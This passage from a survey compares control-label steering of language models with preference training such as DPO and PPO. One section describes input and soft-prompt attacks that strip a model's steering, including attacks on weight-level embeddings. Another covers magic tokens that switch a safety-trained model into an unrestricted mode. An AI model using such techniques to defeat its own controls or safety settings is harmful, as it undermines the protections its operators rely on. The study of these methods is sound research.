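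When a description asked Mancelle-3B to leave out a theme, the model moved towards that theme, apparently because the description still matched the theme's labels. Reversing those labels directly did work, so the weak point is the translation from words into labels.

### Attempts to override the setting

The results change when somebody tries to undo the steering. Castillo and colleagues added text or other input to the end of each question to remove the requested theme while keeping the reply usable. One of their several attacks was a search in which a language model proposed up to eight pieces of text and kept those that weakened the theme. For another, they used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write the text.

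The strongest attacks used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers optimised to replace words in the model's input. They require access to the model's weights. One version could use any numbers, and the other could only blend the numbers that represent real tokens.

The table gives the theme score after each attack on 50 themes, with the share of the original score in brackets.

| Attack | Mancelle-3B, examples | Mancelle-3B, description | Pythia, instruction | Pythia, SteerLM-style list |
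|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30–1.38 | 1.16–1.21 | 1.65–1.68 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Search-based prompts | 1.23 (92%) | 1.02 (88%) | 1.41 (85%) | 0.92 (73%) |
| Trained attacker | 1.33 (96%) | 1.16 (98%) | 1.14 (69%) | 1.01 (82%) |
| Soft prompts, any numbers | 1.06 (81%) | 0.97 (81%) | 0.56 (33%) | 0.44 (36%) |
| Soft prompts, blends of real tokens | 1.24 (91%) | 1.07 (92%) | 0.56 (33%) | 0.51 (42%) |

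Against search-based prompts, Mancelle-3B kept a slightly larger share of its steering, but the instruction version of Pythia started with a stronger theme and still had the strongest at the end. The trained attacker reversed that order for labels from examples and roughly removed the difference for labels from a description.

Soft prompts produced a much wider gap. Mancelle-3B kept most of its control under this kind of attack, but the Pythia models' theme scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.56, not far above the score of about 0.3 that replies get with no steering.

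A separate channel is a plausible reason, since the attacker can affect how Mancelle-3B's decoder uses the labels but can't replace them. The tests also ran at full strength, where the labels for the reply depend only on the theme. At lower strengths, the model mixes in labels it predicts from the conversation, which might give an attacker another way to attack.

Fine-tuning on themed replies may add some robustness by itself. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with far more general training, reached a theme score of 1.24 from a plain instruction but kept only 26% of that score under the search-based attack. The fine-tuned Pythia model with instructions kept 85% of its own. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence at most.

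Mancelle-3B's protection covers its ordinary text input, but the model also stores extra numbers for each token that feed directly into 14 of its layers. When Castillo and colleagues let the attack optimise those numbers as well, the model kept only 28% of its steering. Attacks that changed its internal activity during generation weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other steering methods. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore still defeat the labels. The experiment also used harmless themes such as loans or ecology, so it measured whether a setting survives, not whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

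### What the comparison with Pythia cannot separate

Mancelle-3B differs from the Pythia models in more than the timing of its labels. It has a separate encoder, was trained on different text and received many labels for every passage. Any of these differences could explain its robustness. An experiment on timing alone would need a model with the same encoder but no labels until fine-tuning. Another useful test would use a model trained with labels in its ordinary text stream from the start of pretraining, as in Korbak and colleagues' study.

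The new model also did somewhat worse on general tests. It scored 0.317 on a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning, programming and spelling, compared with 0.338 for Pythia after fine-tuning on the same ordinary conversations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it got 35.0% right and Pythia got 38.6%. It scored 14.0% on programming, compared with Pythia's 15.2%, but it was one point ahead on a set of harder science questions.

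Castillo and colleagues attribute the loss to repeated data, since the model read the same text almost ten times. They reused text because labelling takes a lot of computation. With this repetition, labelling took 5 to 10% of the computing budget. Labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining.

### The matched study with 400 million parameters

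A smaller experiment removes some of these differences. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model with 399 million parameters on the same source documents for the same number of steps. They then trained both on the same conversations, including the themed replies, but without labels for the ordinary model.

Mancelle reached a theme score of 1.51 with labels from example texts. The ordinary model reached 0.76 with an instruction and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned a small add-on for each theme. Directly changing the ordinary model's internal activity raised its score to 1.43 but made the replies unreadable. Under attacks on the input, Mancelle still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method for steering the ordinary model scored above 0.83. The ordinary model kept about as large a share of its steering as Mancelle did, but its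 steering was weak before the attacks.

This is good evidence that training with labels and a separate channel makes a model easier to steer. It is weaker evidence about when to add the labels, because the ordinary model never trained on labelled replies. At the larger size, adding an instruction to the themed replies in fine-tuning raised Pythia's score from 0.45 to 1.61. The same step might have closed most of the gap here, at least when nobody was attacking the model.

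The matched study also casts doubt on repeated data as the main reason for the lower benchmark scores. Both small models repeated their data to a similar extent, yet Mancelle scored 0.154 on the combined measure and the ordinary model 0.221. Mancelle scored 20.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 1.2% on programming problems. The ordinary model scored 30.0% and 10.4%.

The size of the decoder doesn't explain the difference either. Another ordinary model, with the same decoder as Mancelle but no encoder and only 286 million parameters, scored 0.213. One possible cause is that Mancelle has to predict its own labels when it answers a question, while in pretraining it always received labels taken from the text. The gap was much smaller at 3 billion parameters, but the larger comparison used a different pretrained model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

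## Direct comparisons with preference-based training

NVIDIA offered SteerLM as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the natural comparison is with a preference-trained model. Most studies concentrate on either how good the answers are at one setting or how much they change between settings. An ordinary DPO or PPO model has no settings to change, so studies of the second kind usually compare against preference-trained models built for several different trade-offs.

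### Sampling and weighting in SteerLM 2.0

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues introduced SteerLM 2.0, which adds a training stage that compares the model's own replies with the requested label. Fine-tuning on labelled replies doesn't make this comparison. The new stage trains the model to approximate the ideal conditional model given by the Bayes formula. They can't sample from that ideal model directly, so they sample from the existing SteerLM model and correct for the difference between the two.

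In each round, the model writes ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts under the desired label. Each reply then gets the weight

w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) ÷ Q′(y | a, x)

A reward model supplies P(a | x, y), the probability that reply y deserves label a. P(y | x) comes from a model fine-tuned without labels, and Q′(y | a, x) is the probability that the sampling model assigned to the reply. Dividing by Q′, a technique called importance weighting, compensates for replies that the sampling model writes too often or too rarely.

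The program scales the ten weights to add up to one, then subtracts a baseline from each. The baseline is the reply's probability under the current model divided by Q′, also scaled so that the ten values add up to one. Training raises the probability of replies whose weight exceeds their baseline and lowers the probability of the rest.

In the example from the discussion of theory, the ideal shares of vague, brief and full answers under the label "good" are 20%, 50% and 30%. If the fine-tuned model instead writes them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, and the ten samples contain four vague, four brief and two full answers, each vague answer gets a weight of 0.05, each brief one 0.125 and each full one 0.15. All the baselines start at 0.1, so training makes the vague answer less likely and the other two more likely. Once the model reaches the ideal shares, every weight equals its baseline and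 the updates stop.

The reward model outputs scores, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, but the formula requires probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore spread each score over nearby values, using a beta distribution whose width they matched to the training data. A predicted score of 3 gets a standard deviation of about 0.35, so replies with predicted scores far from the requested score get almost no weight.

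Like reinforcement learning, this stage of SteerLM 2.0 samples from the model, scores the samples and makes the poor ones less likely. The main difference is that PPO favours replies with the highest reward, while SteerLM 2.0 favours replies whose scores match the label, such as 2 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness.

### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with plain fine-tuning on Daring Anteater, a collection of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations, and used the result as the starting point for DPO and PPO. They trained the SteerLM models on the same conversations with labels added. One reward model, trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, supplied both SteerLM's labels and PPO's rewards.

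It also chose the training pairs for iterative DPO. In that method, the model first trained on 7,221 pairs ranked by human helpfulness scores, then wrote ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring reply to each.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
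| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a win rate corrected for answer length, and Arena Hard consists of difficult questions, more than half of them about coding. SteerLM 2.0 came first only on MT-Bench. On the other three tests, it scored slightly lower than plain fine-tuning on the same conversations. MT-Bench is the least independent of the four, because Wang and colleagues used it to help choose which version of each model to keep.

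Many of the differences are small. The 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend about 2.4 points either way, so DPO's 3.4-point lead over SteerLM 2.0 is suggestive, and the other gaps could easily be noise. Answer length is unlikely to explain the results, since all five models averaged between 1,440 and 1,520 characters.

Wang and colleagues attribute SteerLM 2.0's MT-Bench score to training on ten similar replies at once, which teaches the model small distinctions that matter when a question has several requirements. This can explain only part of the result, because the original SteerLM scored 8.17, above both DPO and PPO, without such a stage.

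Their explanation for DPO is more convincing. In HelpSteer2, the more helpful reply is usually also the more correct one, so the pairs teach the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. They suspect that PPO did badly on TruthfulQA because PPO's training prompts included few multiple-choice questions.

The methods used the same base model and reward model but different amounts of training. SteerLM 2.0 sampled 400,000 replies over two rounds, while PPO sampled about 8,200 over 64 steps of 128 replies each. It is fairer to compare iterative DPO with one round of SteerLM 2.0, since each sampled ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts. After one round, SteerLM 2.0 scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (8.24 vs. 8.09) but lower on Arena Hard (38.8 vs. 42.5).

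The quality of the data mattered more than the choice of method. When Wang and colleagues used Open Assistant instead of Daring Anteater, adding labels raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.44 and Arena Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. With Daring Anteater, labels added 0.21 on MT-Bench and nothing on Arena Hard. Other fine-tuning experiments also suggest that labels help most when the data are uneven.

In every test, Wang and colleagues requested a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 2 for complexity and verbosity. Their table is good evidence that conditioning on labels can roughly match preference-based training on answer quality, but it contains no evidence about control because the requested values never changed.

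### Quark and PPO

Quark made a similar comparison in 2022 with GPT-2 Large. In each round, Lu and colleagues had the model continue 85,000 prompts conditioned on the token for the highest-reward quantile, then trained it on samples from every quantile. For comparison, they trained the same model with PPO and a KL penalty. The reward in the toxicity task came from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

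The original model wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52% of the test prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%. On story-writing prompts, which differed from the training prompts, the figures were 61% for the original model, 4.8% for PPO and 1.8% for Quark. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by the probability a larger GPT-2 model assigned to it.

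Perspective provided both the training reward and the toxicity scores used for evaluation, so the human ratings are a useful check. On the first set of prompts, raters chose Quark's text as less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's in 12%, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as better than every alternative. On the story prompts, Quark led by 15% to 8%. The two methods were close on sentiment. When the prompt was negative and the aim was a positive continuation, Quark succeeded 46.6% of the time and PPO 43.1%.

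Lu and colleagues also tested what the tokens contributed. Without tokens, the chance of toxic text on their validation prompts was 14.6%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Training only on the best quantile lowered the chance further, to 1.4%, but made the language much less fluent and nearly halved the share of distinct word pairs. Training on the worse samples therefore helped to keep the text varied, and labelling them kept it from becoming much more toxic. The trained model also produced steadily more toxic text as the token changed from best to worst, a range the PPO model did not offer.

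### Chain of Hindsight

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put two responses to the same prompt into one training example, each after a description of its quality. An example might contain a question, "Bad:", a poor answer, "Good:" and a better answer, so the model can compare the two answers as it learns. To keep the model from simply copying the earlier answer, they randomly hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens. After training, the prompt includes the positive description but not the negative one.

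Seventy-five people compared summaries from this method with those from other versions of the same model. The remaining comparisons in each row were ties.

| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning with one label per response | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO and to ordinary labelled fine-tuning by similar margins, which suggests that the latter two were about equally good, though the raters did not compare them directly. PPO scored slightly higher than ordinary labelled fine-tuning on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. So Chain of Hindsight's advantage over PPO in this study seems to come more from showing the model two answers together than from labelling itself.

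Like Quark, the study is mainly of historical interest. It used models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the strength of its PPO baseline depended on how well the researchers tuned it.

### Written feedback and current reinforcement learning

A more recent test comes from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, the study that uses written critiques as labels. Luo and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own responses, labelled with critiques from GPT-5-nano. In a second stage, the model answered new prompts conditioned on a favourable critique. GPT-5-nano then wrote a new critique of each answer, and the model trained on the answer with that critique as its label.

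The main comparison was with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. GPT-5-nano produced the critique and a numerical score together, so both methods learned from the same judge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
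| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct responses only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Critiques as labels, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct responses only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Critiques as labels, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

After the first stage, labelling did slightly worse than discarding the incorrect responses. It caught up with reinforcement learning only when the model trained on fresh samples it had generated itself. Its final lead over the best GRPO result was 0.3 points on both sets of tests, which is too small to mean much. The labelled method's maths average ranged from 32.8 to 38.7 depending on batch size, feedback style and similar choices.

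The labels did provide control. On a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the requested critique was favourable and 17.1% when it described an incoherent answer. A critique that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. It also lowered accuracy to 53.9%, even though it described the answer as correct, so the model didn't fully separate correctness from the use of superfluous code. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen barely changed its behaviour when given the same critiques.

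However, the accuracy under the favourable setting almost exactly matches the model's accuracy after the first stage. The control test therefore seems to have been run before the training that made the method competitive with GRPO. Luo and colleagues didn't report whether the unfavourable settings still worked after that training.

In the second stage, feedback about length also made training unstable. When the favourable critiques praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise for being concise. Removing those critiques fixed this but took away a conciseness setting that users might well want.

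*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model trained with conditional supervised fine-tuning treats feedback as a goal and doesn't use it to work out which parts of an answer made it fail. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones.

Other evidence suggests that imitation can fall well short of reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, which is close to conditioning on success. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a counting task, using the same prompts and automatic checker. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds recovered only 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The experiment had no control tokens and covered one artificial task, so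 it does not contradict Luo and colleagues, but it makes their tie with GRPO harder to generalise.

### Trade-off curves in Rewards-in-Context

A model with one good setting is less useful when people want different things. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the training responses with a reward model for each goal, wrote the scores after the prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the scored examples.

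Few responses in the data scored highly on both goals. To get more, the researchers had the model write 20,000 new responses and requested the maximum score on all goals but one. They then discarded any response that fell below the top 30% on every goal, labelled the rest with their scores and trained again.

A user gives each goal a weight, and software converts the weights into scores to request. Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for any goal with a weight of at least one half. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, the software requests the highest helpfulness score in the data and a harmlessness score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest. This rule gave better results than making the requested score proportional to the weight, which would mean requesting mediocre scores on both goals when their weights are equal.

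Rewards-in-Context compared its method with two kinds of reinforcement learning on four pairs of goals. One trained a separate PPO model for each of five balances between the two goals. The other, Rewarded Soups, trained one PPO model per goal and averaged the models' weights in the requested proportions. Plotting the average score on one goal against the average score on the other gives a curve for each method, and a curve further out offers better trade-offs. The Rewards-in-Context method had the best curve for all four pairs.

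The published results are charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test outputs, with no human check. Both PPO methods started from a model fine-tuned on preferred responses, while Rewards-in-Context started from the base model. Rewards-in-Context had its clearest lead on summaries of Reddit posts, where the initial fine-tuning had made the summaries less faithful to the posts and PPO only partly corrected this.

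The five PPO models took 1,477 GPU hours, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 153 for Rewards-in-Context, or 54 without the new responses. Most of the difference comes from the number of models. A single PPO model took about 300 hours, so the full version of Rewards-in-Context would save about half the GPU hours for a developer who needed only one balance, compared with nine-tenths for one who needed all five.

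### Reinforcement learning with adjustable weights

Reinforcement learning can train one model to handle different balances between objectives. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put each objective's weight at the start of the prompt, in almost the same format as Rewards-in-Context, and trained the model with PPO. They report that its outcomes followed the weights more consistently than those of Rewards-in-Context, that it achieved better trade-offs over a wider range, and that it performed better on weights absent from training. Training took about as much compute as one ordinary PPO run.

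Their objective adds a penalty when the average rewards stray from the requested proportions. In a small test game, a fisherman can spend time fishing or gathering wood, and the user states how much each is worth. Ordinary PPO with a weighted sum of rewards mostly pursued one of the two, even when the weights were fairly balanced. A slight preference for wood can make gathering only wood the best way to maximise the sum. With the penalty, a single model produced mixtures close to the requested ones.

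MAESTRO, the system described in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, states the weights in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and also trains with PPO. It focuses on which weights to use in training. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness it left the model with almost no range of trade-offs. Training on more extreme weights restored the range. MAESTRO therefore tracks which weights the model currently handles worst and samples them more often.

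MAESTRO had the best trade-off curve on most of its tasks. It did much better than other single-model methods, among which the paper includes Rewards-in-Context. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half that of any alternative in the comparison. GPU hours from different studies aren't directly comparable because hardware and settings vary, but this result means we can't generally assume that using supervised labels to get adjustable behaviour takes less compute.

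*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each goal. It mixes the adapters in the requested proportions instead of putting those proportions in the prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt several times with one mixture, and the same proportions determine how much each goal's reward counts.

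A label such as "helpfulness 4" describes a response, so a developer can attach it to existing text and fine-tune on it. A weight such as 0.7 describes what the user wants rather than any particular response, so training on weights requires rewards or comparisons that show which response is better under each weight. With weights, however, the user doesn't have to guess which combinations of scores the model can achieve.

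### Control tokens combined with DPO

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) used control tokens in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 114,000 examples, about half of them with tokens such as "Helpfulness:5", and then applied DPO to 120,000 pairs in which the better response depends on the token.

Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness, response B scores 3, and they are otherwise equal. A is better when there is no token, because higher scores are better, but B is better when a token requests a score of 3, because it matches the request exactly. The same pair can therefore train the model to favor either response, depending on the token, which never happens in ordinary DPO.

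GPT-4 scored the finished models from 1 to 10. The alternatives used the same base model and alignment data. Curry-DPO is a version of DPO that trains on the goals in stages.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Combined method, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
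| Combined method, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Combined method, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, well above every alternative. They took each score, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from the setting that targets it. A user who leaves the model on one setting gets an average between 5.92 and 6.71, which is no better than Curry-DPO. The higher figure is realistic only if something chooses the right token for each request. The table has no row for all three tokens together.

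The results are much stronger evidence of control. Changing one token moved harmlessness from 3.37 to 7.30 and helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09. Supervised fine-tuning with tokens already gave some control, but the DPO stage raised the best helpfulness score from 6.43 to 7.11 and the best harmlessness score from 5.18 to 7.30. Ordinary DPO improved harmlessness without providing control, and Guo and colleagues suggest that it may weaken control learned earlier. They also found that emphasizing the requested score more during training improved both control and quality up to a point, after which quality fell.

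### Magic tokens for switching safety modes

The most closely matched comparison of labels and DPO on the same replies comes from safety training. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write three replies to each risky prompt: a safe and constructive one, an unrestricted one and a refusal. They fine-tuned the model on all three, with a different random string, called a magic token, in the system message for each kind.

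The DPO version was the same model, fine-tuned on the constructive replies alone and then trained on pairs in which constructive replies were preferred to refusals, and both were preferred to unrestricted replies. An automatic classifier gave unsafe responses no marks, refusals half marks, and safe, constructive responses full marks.

| Training | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive replies only | 93.03 | 89.13 |
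| Constructive replies, then DPO | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| All three kinds with magic tokens, constructive mode | 97.55 | 95.03 |

The English scores are practically identical. DPO scored higher on English prompts designed to defeat safety training (97.8 to 95.5), and magic tokens scored higher on the two Chinese sets of such prompts. Si and colleagues used their own classifier, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time, so small differences mean little. They repeated the evaluation with three public classifiers but left out the DPO model.

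The labelled model needed only one stage of training and could also switch modes. In constructive mode, 95.8% of its English responses were constructive, and in refusal mode 88.6% were refusals. The unrestricted mode was less reliable, with only 67.8% unsafe responses, partly because some test prompts were harmless. On the unsafe prompts in one test set, the figure was 71%.

Unlike DPO, conditional fine-tuning has the disadvantage of depending on the control token. A version of the model trained on both languages scored 97.45 in English with the correct tokens, 93.97 with no system message and 90.83 with random strings in place of the tokens. All three scores are higher than the original Qwen model's 78.29, but a preference-trained model doesn't need a token to reach its full score.

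### The cost of annotation

Dong and colleagues estimated that collecting ratings for SteerLM costs about a tenth as much as collecting comparisons. They assumed a single rating per response. For HelpSteer2, an average of 3.41 people rated each response, because Wang and colleagues added two more raters whenever the first three disagreed strongly.

They kept the three ratings that agreed best for each response and discarded about half of all the ratings, which implies that they collected roughly six for each response in the final data set. By Dong and colleagues' count, comparing four responses in pairs takes six judgements. Rating four responses six times each takes 24 ratings, each covering five separate properties. This removes the expected saving, although reliable comparisons would also need more than one judge.

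A developer who collects ratings can use them for preference-based training instead of turning them into labels. Wang and colleagues used the same 21,362 rated responses to build DPO's first set of pairs and to train the reward model behind PPO and SteerLM, so the annotation cost was the same for all three methods in their comparison.

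## Measurements of how closely outputs follow the setting

A model can write excellent replies at its best setting but hardly change them when the user picks another. A useful control changes the requested property in the right direction and by roughly the requested amount, leaves other properties unchanged, and still works when the user changes several settings at once. Few studies of labelled fine-tuning have measured all of these, so some of the best evidence comes from related methods.

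### Putting numbers on control

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat a text as a point whose coordinates are its properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A request is a move from the original text's point to a target point. They measure error as the distance between the target and the model's text, and split it into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested).

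Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. A user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality, but the model's version scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. It is 0.1 too easy and 0.3 too formal, so it misses the target by √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved, 0.3 ÷ 0.42 = 0.71. A test that measured only the direction of the requested change would count this as a success, because the text did get harder.

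For a setting with several levels, another useful measure is how much the output changes with each step. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) varied the setting for each property from 1 to 7 and had a language model rate the results on the same scale. Under perfect control, the rating would rise by one point per step. For 30 of 35 properties, the rating rose more per step with a learned control of adjustable strength than with a numerical instruction such as "formality: 2/7".

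### SteerLM's toxicity and humour settings

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity setting on 100 prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies, choosing from the group that had drawn the most inappropriate responses. They scored SteerLM's replies with the Perspective toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066.

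The average score rose with the setting, but only by 0.04 in total on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than half of that increase came between settings 0 and 3. The difference between 6 and 9 was 0.008, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. The averages may also hide a wider range of toxicity, since a few extremely toxic replies among many harmless ones could produce the same score as replies that were all slightly rude.

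The training data may partly explain this. SteerLM was trained on ordinary conversations with an assistant, which probably contain few extremely toxic replies. Si and colleagues' magic tokens separated safe and unsafe replies much more clearly, but their model was trained on replies written specifically to differ in safety.

The evidence on humour consists of two prompts. When asked to tell a joke, SteerLM told one at a humour setting of 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or lower. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a playful reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. Control seems gradual on the second prompt, but on the first the behaviour appears to switch somewhere between 6 and 9. Dong and colleagues point out that declining to joke could suit a chatbot with a formal persona.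 However, failing at a simple request is also a side effect of the lower humour setting.

### Labels that rise and fall together

Some settings are hard to change separately because their labels rarely differ in the training data. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity, and 0.06 with verbosity.

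Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that two ratings have in common, which is 89% for helpfulness and correctness. Among responses with the same helpfulness score, correctness therefore typically varies by only about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4, assuming a linear relationship. Verbosity varies by about 0.76 points, nearly the same as in the whole collection. The training data therefore includes many helpful replies, both short and long, but very few that are helpful and wrong, so a model trained on it has few examples to learn from for a request such as helpfulness 4 and correctness 1.

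Losing that combination matters little, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Other correlations reflect how people usually write more than what the labels mean. For example, difficult texts are often formal, but they don't have to be. A model trained only on difficulty labels would learn to make difficult replies formal, and would also pick up any other unlabeled traits that usually accompany difficulty. Adding a formality label would let the user request a difficult but informal reply, although the model would have few examples of that combination to learn from.

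Disagreement between raters also makes it difficult to teach a model fine steps of verbosity or complexity, or to check afterwards whether it follows them. Even in the cleaned HelpSteer2 data, rater agreement was only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity.

### Length, where a program can count

Measuring length avoids the problem of disagreement, because a program can count the words. *Ruler* (2024) puts a token such as "[MLT:50]" before each training response to record its approximate number of words. The training data contained about 121,000 responses in nine length groups. The table shows how often the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B stayed within a fairly generous range around the target, such as 41 to 60 words for a target of 50. It compares this model with Meta's chat version, which received the target as an ordinary instruction.

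| Target in words | Training responses | Chat version, instruction | Length token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 12.5% | 73.0% |
| 150 | 20,000 | 50.5% | 87.5% |
| 300 | 10,333 | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 500 | 2,317 | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| 700 | 497 | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| Over 800 | 8,082 | 30.5% | 36.5% |

The token worked well at most lengths but did worse than the instruction at 700 words, where training examples were scarce. The model also did poorly above 800 words despite having more than 8,000 examples, so scarcity is not the only problem. The two models were also fine-tuned on different data, so the table is not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from the token.

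When nobody specified a length, the model generated its own length token and then matched it 88% of the time. Most of these tokens were for 150 or 300 words, which presumably suited the questions. Specifying a length that doesn't suit the prompt would be a harder test.

In *Hansel*, Song, Lee and Ko (2024) provide a better-matched comparison by fine-tuning the same 2.7-billion-parameter model, Phi-2, in three ways: without length information, with the target length in the prompt, and with repeated tokens that count down the remaining words. For a 25-word reply, the first token indicates that two blocks of ten words and five extra words remain. Another token follows after those five words and then after every ten. The model learns to generate these tokens itself, and the software hides them from the user.

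The table shows the average error in words on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations with mostly short replies.

| Training | Target 5 | Target 20 | Target 50 | Target 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without lengths | 5.17 | 13.62 | 43.11 | 122.99 |
| Length written in the prompt | 0.15 | 0.33 | 2.01 | 18.51 |
| Countdown tokens | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 2.07 |

Stating the length once in each training example removes most of the error, so a plain number works well as a control token. The countdown helps mainly with lengths far from those in the training data. This is unusually good evidence that a model can follow settings beyond the range it trained on, but the result may not carry over to properties like humour, which have no equivalent of a running count.

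For length control, having a model count as it writes may matter more than training it. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 to write countdown markers in its output. On one set of instructions, strict compliance with the requested length rose from below 30% to above 95% without any fine-tuning. Capable models can be far off without such help. In *Length Value Model* (2026), closed models missed exact targets by 66% to 135% on average, though the targets were in tokens, which are harder to track than words.

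Similar tokens can limit how long a model reasons before it answers. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) divides the token budget into eighths and inserts a token at each division to indicate how much remains. Training used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, starting with a budget of 6,000 tokens. At that point, 47.0% of the model's answers to a set of maths problems finished within 2,000 tokens. After further training with budgets of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, this rose to 86.8%, and accuracy at the 2,000-token budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%. Compliance rose at every budget, so some of this improvement may come from the model writing shorter answers in general.

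### Learned tokens for a frozen model

Two studies from 2026 keep the language model's weights fixed and train only the embeddings of new control tokens, so adding a setting does not change how the model behaves when the tokens are absent.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* uses a separate token for each of 15 behaviours, including answering in Spanish, writing in lower case and using 50 to 70 words. In training, one copy of the model receives a question with a written instruction, and an identical copy receives the question with the token instead. The instruction is compressed into the token by adjusting the token's embedding so that the second copy's predictions match the first's as closely as possible.

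A second stage teaches the model to combine behaviours. The researchers freeze the behaviour tokens and train one more token, meaning "and", to go between them. They train it on pairs of behaviours and the matching pairs of instructions. They also push its embedding away from those of the individual behaviours so that it doesn't come to represent any one of them.

Four behaviours never appeared in the training of "and": German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and exactly three sentences. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied all the requests at once, averaged over the possible orders. The "new" columns cover combinations that include at least one of these four behaviours.

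| Method | Two behaviours, used in training | Two behaviours, new | Three behaviours, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
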